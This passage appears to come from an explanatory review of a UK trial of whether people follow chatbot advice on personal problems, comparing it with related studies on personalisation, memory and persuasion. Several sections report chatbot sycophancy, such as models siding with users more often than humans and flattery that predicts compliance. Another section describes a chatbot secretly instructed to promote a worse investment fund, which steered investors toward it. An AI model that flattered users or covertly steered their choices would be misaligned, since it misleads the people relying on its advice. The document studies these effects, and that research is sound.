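|---|---|---|
| Health | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Relationships | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Careers | 64.8% | 61.4% |

In both versions, the rate for each of the three topics is lower than the rate for the whole advice group, even though these were the topics the group was supposed to discuss. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so either other topics raised the overall rate or the researchers counted people differently.

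The ten categories also included sleep, stress and money, but too few people discussed these other topics to explain why the overall rate was higher than the average for the three topics compared. In the first version, about 1,950 members of the advice group completed the follow-up, and 75.6% of them, or about 1,470 people, had followed the advice. The topic comparison covered 1,698 people. Even if all of the other 250 or so had followed the advice, the rate among those 1,698 would have to be 72%, and an even split between the three topics gives only 69%.

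So the topic rates almost certainly use a different denominator, which Luettgau and colleagues do not explain. They may have counted people who missed the follow-up as not having followed the advice, which would lower the first version's overall rate from 75.6% to about 72%. Until this is clear, the topic figures are better for ranking topics than for estimating how many people followed advice on each.

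The ranking is the same in both versions, though if the August 2026 version includes the original participants, that overlap partly explains the agreement. In the first version, only the difference between health and careers was too large to put down to chance.

People chose their own topics, so we can't conclude that health advice is more persuasive. It may be easier to carry out in two to three weeks. Someone who sleeps badly can stop drinking coffee in the evening without anyone's permission, but someone who wants a promotion needs their manager's approval and a vacancy at their company. Trust may also contribute, since more people in the Oxford Internet Institute's survey trusted language models for information about health than for advice on relationships.

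It is a little worrying that health comes first, because people in the Oxford-led trial often misjudged medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. But much of the health advice in the UK trial was probably about sleep, exercise and diet, where mistakes usually do less harm.

### Serious problems

To check whether people followed the advice so readily because their problems were trivial, Luettgau and colleagues asked everyone in the advice group how severe their problem was and had an autograder rate its severity from the conversation. The autograder's lowest level was for things like misplacing an object or complaining about the weather. Moderate work stress was in the middle, job loss was one level below the top, and the top level was for emergencies and life-threatening situations.

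The participants' severity ratings correlated modestly with the autograder's (0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both ranked everyone in the same order). The researchers combined the two ratings into a single severity score using principal component analysis, a method for merging overlapping measures.

People with problems of intermediate severity were the most likely to report following the chatbot's advice. People with very severe problems were the least likely, at 62% in the first version and about 64% in the August 2026 version, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

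This pattern has several plausible explanations. People with trivial problems may not bother to act, while people with serious ones may lack the energy or money. Advice on serious problems may also take longer to carry out. For example, someone with severe depression whom a chatbot tells to see a specialist may not get an appointment within three weeks. People may also trust a chatbot less when the problem is serious, which would be reassuring. The severity scores don't show which of these explanations are correct.

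### High-stakes advice

Luettgau and colleagues scored the stakes of the advice separately from the seriousness of the problem, because the two don't always match. Autograders picked the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rated it on three scales.

| Scale | Example of a low score | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Reading something, making a small purchase | Marriage, divorce, a major career change |
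| Difficulty of reversing it | Sending a message | Some medical decisions and legal actions |
| Time needed | Up to five minutes | More than eight hours |

If the chatbot's main advice to Anna was to message her manager and ask for a meeting, the stakes were low, because she could do it in a few minutes and cancel the next day. If it told her to resign and retrain as a nurse, the stakes were high on all three scales. The researchers again combined the ratings into one score, giving more weight to consequences and reversibility than to time. The stakes of the advice correlated only weakly with the severity of the problem (0.18).

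In the first version, more than 60% of people followed the advice when its stakes were high or very high. Both Japanese accounts of the August 2026 version put the figure at over 65%. Whether people followed high-stakes advice less often than low-stakes advice is disputed.

In the first version, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relation between the stakes and how often people followed the advice. People in the advice group followed it slightly less often as the stakes rose, but the interval just includes zero (estimate −0.08, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.01).

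Converted roughly into percentages, the best estimate is that a person whose advice had stakes two standard deviations above average was about 4 percentage points less likely to follow it than a person whose advice had average stakes. The interval runs from a drop of about 9 points to a tiny rise. "No clear relation" is therefore a fair description of the first version, but "no relation" would not be, because the interval includes a 9-point drop, which would be worth knowing about.

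The August 2026 version may have found a small decline. ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that advice-following fell slightly for more important problems, though the wording could refer to severity, stakes or both. 山下 writes that people accepted the advice without much regard to how serious the consequences were, which is compatible with a slight fall. A decline wouldn't contradict the first version, from 2025, because its estimate of the slope was too uncertain to establish whether there was one. With 6,474 people, the interval around the same estimate would be about −0.13 to −0.03, which would count as a detectable decline.

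### Do people ignore the consequences?

The trial gives rather weak support to Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that users "did not calibrate their reliance" on the advice to the stakes, meaning that people trusted the chatbot about as much on decisions that could change their lives as on ones that hardly mattered. The finding would be important if true, because people normally check more carefully before they do something they can't undo.

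The biggest problem is that the stakes score and the participant's answer may refer to different pieces of advice. Suppose the chatbot's main suggestion to Anna was to change careers, but it also told her to update her CV. The autograder would score the conversation as high-stakes. If Anna updated her CV but stayed in her job, she could truthfully report that she had followed the advice, and the results would count her as someone who followed high-stakes advice.

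The trial also had very few extreme cases. In the first version, only seven people were in the "very high" stakes groups that Luettgau and colleagues left out of their chart because the groups were too small. The trial provides almost no information about decisions like divorce or giving up a career, for which the claim is most worrying.

Errors in the scores would make a real decline harder to see. If the autograders sometimes mistook a minor suggestion for a major one, the high-stakes group would include some people who received low-stakes advice, and the two groups would look more alike than they were. This may have happened in the hobby group, where more than 60% of people whose advice was scored as high-stakes reported following it. It seems unlikely that so many people made irreversible decisions about hobbies such as board games. Some hobby advice probably scored highly because learning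 a skill takes a long time.

The trial also did not randomly assign how high-stakes the advice was. A chatbot is more likely to discuss resignation with someone who already wants to resign, and that person is more likely to go through with it. This could hide any general tendency to be more cautious about high-stakes advice.

Even if the scores were accurate and the assignment random, a more basic problem would remain, because following high-stakes advice is often the right thing to do. The autograders rated only the consequences of acting on the advice, not those of doing nothing. Advice to get a lump checked might receive a low score because the check takes a morning and commits the patient to very little, but ignoring the lump could be fatal. Someone with good judgement would follow good advice and reject bad advice at every level of stakes, so the rate at which people follow advice need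 not fall as the stakes rise.

Much of the advice may well have been good. The safety filter did not flag replies more often in high-stakes conversations, although it flagged so few that this is a weak test. In two studies reported in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular answers on Reddit, a discussion website. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and judged it more effective. They also preferred GPT-4o to its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Popular Reddit answers are not a very high standard, but they are a realistic one because many people would otherwise ask strangers online.

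A better test would vary the quality of the advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one clearly better than the other. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale did not weaken its influence. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

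This is much stronger evidence of misplaced trust than anything in the UK trial, because there was a right answer and many people abandoned it. It still doesn't show whether people become more careful as the stakes rise. Testing that would also require varying how much money was at risk, and choosing a virtual fund is very different from making a decision about a marriage.

Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes other research in which people tended to adopt an AI's answers without thinking critically about them. They did better when the AI was right and considerably worse when it was wrong. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, report that participants in one of their studies were equally persuaded by human advisers and language models, although they rated the humans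 as more trustworthy. But when the researchers varied the quality of the AI's reasons, people seldom adopted badly justified advice, according to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues.

Luettgau and colleagues also describe their high rates as surprising, given people's well-documented reluctance to take advice from machines, known as "algorithm aversion". They saw no sign of it, but they had no group that received the same advice from a person. Perhaps 90% would have followed a human adviser, which would mean that participants were averse to the chatbot. Landes and colleagues and Greubel and colleagues did include human advisers, and neither study found that people resisted the AI more.

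The trial supports only a narrower claim about stakes, that most people reported following some advice even when the conversation included a consequential suggestion. That is a good reason to study the question properly, but it doesn't show that people are reckless.

### Who followed the advice more often

In the first version, religious people, younger people and more frequent chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference by gender or education.

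Religion had the strongest association with following the advice. If 75% of people follow the advice overall, the estimate corresponds to about 79% of religious participants and 70% of the others. The associations with age and chatbot use were much smaller, at less than two percentage points for each step up in age bracket or frequency of use, and their 95% intervals only just excluded zero. These two findings are exploratory and could easily disappear in another sample.

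Luettgau and colleagues suggest that these groups may be at greater risk if a chatbot gives harmful advice, but acknowledge that they don't know why the groups differ. Religious participants might be more willing to take advice from anyone, or they might bring problems that are easier to act on. Frequent users may trust chatbots more, but they may also have learned to ask questions that get useful answers.

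Participants' stated intentions were better than their demographics at predicting whether they followed the advice. Right after the conversation, they rated how likely they were to follow it, and each extra point on that scale would raise a 75% chance of following it to about 85%. This is expected, since people who plan to do something are more likely to report having done it, but it suggests that the follow-up answers were not random.

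Participants who found the advice more surprising were also slightly more likely to follow it, by about two percentage points per point on the scale. This is less obvious, because an experiment reported in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that surprising advice should be followed less often. In that experiment, the intuitiveness of health advice often affected its credibility more than whether it came from a nurse or an AI, so people seem to prefer advice that fits what they already believe.

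The two findings may be compatible. The statistical model for the UK trial controlled for intention, so it compared people who were equally inclined to follow the advice. Those who found a suggestion implausible would mostly have had little intention of following it. Among equally willing people, surprising advice may have been easier to remember than familiar advice, such as cutting down on coffee to treat insomnia, or less likely to be something they had already tried.

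All of these are correlations, as is a link between flattery and advice-following that Luettgau and colleagues found in a later exploratory analysis. Personalisation was the only factor randomised within the advice group that they found to raise advice-following, and its effect was small.

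## What changed when the chatbot knew more about the person or was instructed differently

In the first version of the trial, 77.7% of people followed the advice when the chatbot had their personal information, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, or about one extra person in every 24. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the real effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear effect of the other two factors, the safety-oriented prompt and the actionable prompt, on whether people followed the advice.

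### Safety and actionability

Neither prompt made a detectable difference to well-being, either right after the conversation or at the follow-up. The prompts also didn't change how much better people said the advice had made them feel.

The result for the actionable prompt is more surprising, because a specific step should be easier to take than a vague one. But nearly every message to the advice group contained advice, whichever prompt was used. The question about whether people had followed the advice may also have hidden an effect, because it allowed only a yes or no. If specific instructions had led Anna to carry out five suggestions instead of one, she would still have answered "yes".

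The researchers could also have missed a small effect. With about 1,000 people in each group being compared, they would miss a true difference of three percentage points more often than not.

A more cautious chatbot didn't noticeably deter people from taking its advice, which is mildly good news for developers. But the safety-oriented prompt didn't measurably reduce harmful advice either, so the trial gives little reason to choose one prompt over the other.

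### Personal information and well-being

At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 higher on well-being than people whose chatbot didn't (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). If the score is in standard deviations, as such scores usually are, that gain is very small, a sixth of the smallest effect that Akbulut and colleagues set out to detect in their own trial.

People who received personalised advice showed no gain over the hobby group, with an estimated difference of almost exactly zero (interval from −0.06 to 0.06). Luettgau and colleagues think that personal information probably offset a loss of well-being from discussing a problem. The trial found such a loss right after the conversation, but no clear loss at the follow-up. By a rough calculation, even people without personalisation were only about 0.05 below the hobby group at that point, which is within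 the range of chance.

Personalisation also had a small effect on how people rated the advice. People rated how much the advice made them feel better on a five-point scale. When the chatbot had personal information, those who followed its advice gave ratings 1.09 points higher than those who didn't. Without personal information, the gap was 0.90 points.

The three favourable results all come from the same people, and someone who is feeling well may be more likely to report all three, so they are less convincing than three independent results would be. A design with three factors also produces seven effects on every outcome, counting the combinations. If none of these effects were real, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

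Luettgau and colleagues argue that their Bayesian analysis of the ratings doesn't need a correction for false alarms. This is only partly right, because Bayesian methods guard against false alarms if they start from the assumption that large effects are unlikely, but they don't do so automatically.

### Did the effect survive in the August 2026 version?

Neither 山下 nor ぱふぅ家のホームページ gives separate results for the three factors in the August 2026 version. But rates of advice-following across the eight advice conditions differed by at most 4.7 percentage points, so personalisation can't have raised them by more than that.

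The effect was probably smaller in the larger sample, and it may have disappeared. Chance alone could account for most of that spread, and a real effect of four points would have widened it to about seven. This assumes that the figures are raw percentages from conditions of roughly equal size. The two accounts contain no similar clue about personalisation and well-being.

### Better advice or a feeling of being understood

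Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personal information made the chatbot's advice more feasible and useful. For example, if the chatbot knows that Anna sleeps badly and has debts, it might advise her to ask for a pay rise without threatening to resign, and she might follow this advice because it fits her situation. They favour this explanation over another, in which the chatbot gives Anna the same advice as everyone else but mentions her debts, and she follows it because she feels understood.

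In the half of the advice group whose chatbot had no personal information about them, people who received more advice tended to follow it more often. When the chatbot did have personal information, the relation was, if anything, reversed. Perhaps a chatbot that knows little about someone has to make more suggestions before one is usable.

But this is weak evidence, because neither relation was clearly different from zero on its own. The estimate for the personalised half also lies outside its published interval, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Luettgau and colleagues infer that people with a personalised chatbot were more likely to follow any particular piece of its advice, but the trial can't establish that from one yes-or-no answer per person.

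The extra advice-following also can't explain much of the gain in well-being. At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. Even if following the advice caused all of this difference, four extra followers per 100 people would raise average well-being by less than 0.005, or a tenth of the gain from personalisation. Either the advice was better for people who would have followed some advice anyway, or the conversation itself helped, or the gain was due to chance.

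Participants rated the advice for concreteness, safety, value and surprise, but these ratings don't show whether they felt understood. A better test would compare two chatbots that both have the personal information. One would use it to choose its advice without mentioning it, and the other would mention it but give everyone the same advice.

### Whether a longer memory would have larger effects

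Commercial chatbots can remember details from tens or hundreds of conversations, far more than the chatbot in the trial had. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that their estimate may be a "lower bound" and that personalisation could have a larger effect in ordinary use. This is possible, but the interval around their estimate includes effects close to zero, and more information about a person doesn't necessarily lead to better advice.

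Akbulut and colleagues tested memory directly in the five-day Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice. The 992 participants had one conversation of 15 to 20 minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots:

- The control chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which the researchers updated every night.
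- The survey chatbot received the same profile of the person every day. A language model had written it from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, life events, work, hobbies, politics and goals.

After every conversation, participants reported how willing they were to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions. On the last day they also did a task in which the chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The researchers had led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible.

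The table gives the differences from the control chatbot in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Outcome | Memory chatbot | Survey chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the replies were personalised | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Willingness to take its advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Closeness to the chatbot, first day | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
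| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Belief that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23* | −0.16* |
| Confidence in their own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Regret about what they shared or decided | 0.08 | 0.13 |

People clearly noticed the personalisation, but at first it made them less willing to take the chatbot's advice, the opposite of the UK result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. In a footnote, they give a better explanation, which is that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control chatbot. The first-day results may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts more than the use of personal information.

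The change over the five days is a better test of memory, since only the memory chatbot learned more about the person each day. Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups. By the fifth day, the survey group was about 0.19 points below the control group on the researchers' scale, down from 0.39, and the memory group was about 0.26 points below, down from 0.34. The memory group's gap narrowed too little to distinguish from chance, and four days of accumulated memory could have changed willingness by anything from −0.1 to 0.3 points compared with the control chatbot.

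The Google DeepMind trial doesn't support the idea that memory makes people much more likely to follow advice. The best evidence for it is that the memory group accepted more plausible suggestions in the final task, but that result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The trial doesn't refute the idea either, because participants had only five conversations, far fewer than a regular user has, and the researchers asked them how willing they were to take advice, not whether they had acted on it weeks later.

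Repeated use may matter more than memory. Even people using the control chatbot felt closer to it and found it more useful as the days went by. People also became more willing to take advice, but the daily topics probably contributed to that. They began with designing an ideal relationship and ended with planning a difficult conversation, which lends itself much better to practical advice.

The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the memory chatbot than with the control chatbot, which would give a commercial product more to personalise with. People in the control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, while those in the survey group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts.

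Akbulut and colleagues report no measure of well-being, but they describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues that had one. Several of the UK trial's researchers also worked on that earlier trial. Kirk and colleagues found that letting a chatbot see past conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health, although it made them more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. This finding is a reason to doubt that longer memory would turn the UK trial's tiny gain in well-being into a large one.

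### Flattery

A chatbot that knows someone well could also use that knowledge to tell them what they want to hear. Luettgau and colleagues had an autograder score the chatbot's sycophancy in each conversation, and the overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. The published estimate, 0.30, lies outside its interval of −0.05 to 0.13. The researchers seem to have swapped it with the estimate for user engagement, 0.04, which is the midpoint of that interval.

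The researchers then split sycophancy into its components. People followed the advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more and when its language was more approval-seeking. With one more unit on either score, a 75% chance of following the advice would rise to about 82%.

The researchers did this analysis after seeing that the overall score predicted nothing, and testing several components makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance. It is also unclear what caused what. If Anna has a sensible plan to speak to her manager, the chatbot may praise it, and she may carry it out because she had already decided to.

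Experiments can avoid this problem by varying how sycophantic the advice is. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University published such research in *Science* in March 2026. To test how often chatbots side with users, they first gave 11 models questions from existing collections of personal advice and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, according to Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026). The models validated the user's behaviour 49% more often than humans did.

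That figure is a ratio, so if humans had sided with the user 40% of the time, the models would have done so about 60% of the time. People who answer strangers on a forum devoted to judging behaviour may also be harsher than friends would be. Malwarebytes adds that the chatbots sided with users to keep them engaged, but comparing chatbot and human replies can't show why the chatbots agree so often.

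In an example from Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026), a user had held a party without inviting their younger sister, whose feelings were hurt. The reply called the decision understandable and assured the user that it didn't mean they cared for her any less.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, the Stanford team found in follow-up experiments that sycophantic advice reduced participants' intentions to behave considerately towards others in a conflict. This is stronger evidence that flattery affects people than the correlation in the UK trial, but it concerns a different outcome. The UK researchers measured whether users followed advice and how those users felt. If a chatbot persuaded someone that they owed their sister no apology, that person might feel fine three weeks later, and the trial would not have measured the harm to the sister.

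Stanford University (2026) reports that researchers made models less sycophantic, and that even having a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Future trials could use the same methods to give people similar advice with and without flattery, then compare what they do.

Flattery doesn't necessarily give a chatbot more influence over decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

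## Whether reported following shows that AI changed behaviour

Most of the advice group reported following the chatbot's advice, but that doesn't show that the chatbot changed what they did. Some may not have done what it suggested, and others may have done it for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

Suppose another participant, Tom, has a sore knee and has booked a doctor's appointment before he joins the trial. He chooses to talk about his health, and the chatbot tells him to see a doctor. He goes to his appointment and reports at the follow-up that he followed the advice. His answer is true, but he would have gone without the chatbot. In the results, he counts the same as someone who had ignored a lump for months and saw a doctor only because the chatbot told them to.

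People who worry about AI advice are mostly worried about cases like the person with the lump, whose behaviour depends on what the chatbot says. If most participants were like Tom, both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice would be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

### Why people might say yes

Some participants may have said they followed the advice because it seemed more cooperative, especially as they had been paid to discuss a problem with a chatbot. This pressure was probably mild, since they answered on a screen. Some may even have felt pressure to say they hadn't followed the advice, because the researchers had told them to treat it with caution.

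Memory is a bigger problem. After two to three weeks, Anna may remember deciding to ask her manager for a meeting and report that she asked. Such mistakes would also strengthen the link between people's intentions right after the conversation and their answers at the follow-up.

Much everyday advice is also easy to follow by accident. Almost anyone told to "make time for yourself" can think of an evening in the past fortnight when they did. Advice to cut down on coffee is more specific, but some people would have drunk less that fortnight anyway.

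The chatbot may also have recommended what people already wanted to do. Cheung's donation experiment shows how easily this can happen. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide £97 between a person and a malaria charity, it gave everything to the charity all 20 times. But when it advised real people and named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A person who planned to give £30, was told that £30 was a thoughtful choice and then gave £30 could honestly report following the advice.

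### What the hobby group can rule out

The hobby group provides the best reply to these doubts. The same researchers asked its members the same question after the same delay, and about 20 percentage points fewer of them reported following advice. If politeness and poor memory produced all the positive answers, the two groups should have given them at about the same rate. Random assignment also probably gave both groups similar numbers of people like Tom. So the conversations about problems must have made some difference to the answers.

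However, they could have made that difference without changing anyone's behaviour. If Tom had been assigned to the hobby group, he would have talked about fishing and still seen his doctor on Tuesday. At the follow-up, he would have had no medical advice to connect with the visit, so he might well have answered "no". He could therefore add to the gap between the groups even though he would have seen his doctor in either one. Random assignment gives both groups similar plans, but only the advice group has conversations likely to touch on them.

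The problem grows with the amount of advice. The earlier rough figures were nine chatbot messages with advice in a conversation about a problem and four in one about a hobby. If each of those messages had a one-in-ten chance of suggesting something the person would have done anyway, 61% of the advice group and 34% of the hobby group could truthfully report following some advice. That 27-point gap is larger than the real one, even though the advice in this example influenced nobody. The example is invented, but it shows that coincidence is a serious alternative explanation.

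The groups also received different kinds of advice. Someone who can't sleep has more reason to try a suggestion right away than someone who hears about a new board game. Hobby suggestions may cost money or need other people. People in the advice group were also under slightly more pressure to say they had followed advice, because they knew that getting it was the purpose of the conversation. Someone who had chatted about gardening might not remember being given any.

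Some of these differences could make the gap understate the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot persuaded many people in the hobby group to try a new recipe, subtracting their answers removes real influence as well as answers given out of politeness. The gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on influence. Still, it is a better starting point than the full three-quarters, and it suggests that about 20 people in 100 gave a different answer because they had discussed a problem rather than a hobby.

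This objection applies less to the personalisation result from the first version, because everyone in that comparison discussed a problem and received about the same density of advice. But the effect was small, and a chatbot that has read Tom's answers about his health can also more easily recommend the appointment he has already made.

### When researchers observed the choice

In other experiments, researchers recorded what people chose, usually with money at stake, so they did not have to rely on anyone's memory.

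Cheung's experiment had 572 participants, about 420 of whom decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give away. The rest served as human advisers. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Chance could explain these differences, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The chatbot's effect, calculated from the published test results, could be anywhere from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice.

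Before the conversation, people in the two advice groups said how much they planned to give. This amount accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final decisions, so most of them seem to have stayed fairly close to their plan. People who talked to the chatbot reported that the advice changed their minds slightly more than people who talked to a human adviser reported, but the two groups' final donations didn't differ detectably, even after the researchers adjusted for the original plans.

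This is a useful but limited warning about self-reports. The difference in reported mind-changing was small, and was no longer clear when the researchers excluded people who wrongly suspected that their human adviser was a chatbot. Advice might also have made some people more generous and others less so, which would leave the average unchanged.

Three investment experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, found more influence. They involved more than 1,250 people in total. Antipov (2026) describes the design in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change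 the amount. The researchers measured influence by comparing the two decisions.

In all three experiments, AI and human advice had about the same influence. One experiment measured trust, and people who trusted AI less were keener to have a human adviser but no less likely to take the AI's recommendations into account. So a person's attitude to AI is a poor guide to how much its advice will influence them, at least for investment advice. Musso and Kappes (2023) had earlier presented two experiments of this kind, probably two of the three, on a conference poster. In one, 138 participants received advice over 32 rounds of investment, and in the other, 578 participants received advice over 26 rounds.

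Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found that participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. The three experiments involved 1,176 people and real payments.

These experiments compared advisers with each other. The fund-choice experiment by Greubel and colleagues also had a group that received no advice. Each investor decided how much to invest per period, from 15 to 100 units of play money, which the researchers later converted into pounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

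Which fund was better depended on the size of the payment. An 80-unit payment would leave about 71.0 units in the first fund before any growth (0.91 × 78) and about 71.8 in the second (0.97 × 74). The first fund was better for payments of 66 units or less. The index's movements did not affect which fund was better, so a cautious investor and a bold one should have made the same choice.

The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen fund and did not tell investors. The 3,700 participants included people who played advisers and banks. The comparison between the neutral chatbot and no advice involved 900 investors, about 300 in each group.

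| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Another participant acting as adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund therefore changed the decision of at least 29 investors in every 100. This estimate doesn't depend on investors reporting that they followed the advice, and coincidence cannot explain the result because the researchers randomly chose which fund the chatbot promoted.

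But choosing the worse fund cost investors less than ten pence, at the experiment's exchange rate and average growth. Although they couldn't easily see how small the difference was, they knew the sums at stake were modest, and trusting an adviser may have seemed more sensible than doing the arithmetic.

### Why advice moved some choices and not others

One explanation is that people already know roughly how generous they want to be, but few have an opinion about the fees of two invented funds. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives further evidence that people are easy to sway when they lack an answer of their own. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions, and the researchers made sure that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people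 without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less.

Another explanation is that the fund chatbot had a side to promote, whereas the donation chatbot was told only to stay on the topic. A different donation experiment helps to separate the two explanations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told an AI to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average (95% interval 17 to 26) than people who chatted about a neutral subject. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. The experiment had 2,888 participants, and some of the UK trial's researchers worked on it.

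So an AI can change how much people give, even though generosity is a matter of personal values. The instruction to persuade probably explains much of the difference from Cheung's result, but other differences may also have contributed. The experiments used different models and charities, and giving away part of £1 is easier than giving away part of £97. When the researchers asked people to make a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any influence from the earlier conversation.

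A chatbot's advice can favour one course of action even when nobody has instructed it to promote anything. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their household finances. The AI generally recommended cutting back, and the conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Many people may not have known what to do about rising prices, so even general advice gave them somewhere to start.

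The chatbots in the UK trial had no product to sell, which makes them more like the donation adviser that mostly agreed with people. But many participants may have had no settled view about how to treat insomnia or negotiate a salary. The chatbots plausibly had more influence on practical questions like these than on whether to leave a partner. The trial can't confirm this because the researchers didn't record what people would have done without the advice.

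### How to measure influence on life decisions

In a better trial, the researchers would first ask people what they already planned to do over the next three weeks. Tom would mention his appointment, and the researchers would know not to credit the chatbot with it.

They would then randomly choose which advice the chatbot gave from options that experts considered equally sound. Suppose it advised half of a group of poor sleepers to get up at the same time every day and the other half to keep their phones out of the bedroom. At the follow-up, the researchers would ask everyone about both habits without mentioning the chatbot. If 40% of those advised to get up at a fixed time did so, compared with 30% of the others, the advice would have changed the behaviour of about 10 people in every 100. If the researchers had asked only whether people followed the advice, they would have counted all 40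 as having changed their behaviour because of it.

A third group that had no conversation would show whether talking to the chatbot changed either habit at all. The researchers would also need records that don't depend on memory, such as data from a sleep tracker or confirmation of a medical appointment, collected with the participants' consent.

Financial researchers already have such records. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) matched investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their trades. After investors began using the assistant, their investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Investors chose whether to use it, so the result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial would provide, but it doesn't depend on what they remembered or were willing to admit.

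Researchers could not ethically assign some people to be told they should divorce. For decisions like this, they could first ask each person how likely they were to go through with it, then randomly delay access to the chatbot for half of them. When the delayed group got access, researchers could compare what the two groups had done so far.

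## How well-being was measured and what happened to it

People can follow advice without feeling better, so Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being separately from behaviour. Participants filled in questionnaires covering eight areas just before the conversation, just after it, and again at the follow-up.

| Area | Typical content of the questions |
|---|---|
| Depression | Having little interest in things, feeling down or hopeless |
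| Anxiety | Feeling nervous or on edge, being unable to stop worrying |
| Sleep | Trouble falling asleep, waking during the night |
| Physical symptoms | Headaches, back pain and similar complaints |
| General well-being | Feeling cheerful and rested, satisfaction with life |
| Social well-being | Belonging to a community, having something to contribute |
| Work | How often the job makes the person feel bored, angry or enthusiastic |
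| Mood | Feeling excited, upset, sleepy or alert |

The 90 questions included four about sleep and six about physical symptoms. If the researchers kept the mood and work questionnaires at their usual length, roughly 50 were about emotions, in general or at work.

In their standard form, many of these questions cover a period of time, which is the past two weeks for depression and anxiety and usually the past month for work. A 20-minute chat can't change how often someone felt hopeless last week, so any change right after the conversation must come from the questions about current mood or from people remembering the same weeks more favourably. The immediate effect on mood may well have been larger than the effect on the overall score. The standard periods suit the follow-up better, although a question about the past month would still include a week or two from before the conversation.

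### From 90 answers to one score

Someone who sleeps badly is more likely to feel low, worry and dislike their job. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such patterns. It weights each question according to how closely its answers follow the common pattern, then adds the weighted answers into a single score. In the trial, a higher score meant better well-being.

The example below uses only three questions, with invented weights and answers. Each answer is measured in standard deviations from the average participant's answer before the conversation, so Anna starts out less satisfied and more worried than the average participant.

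| | Weight | Before | Just after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Worry | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trouble sleeping | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
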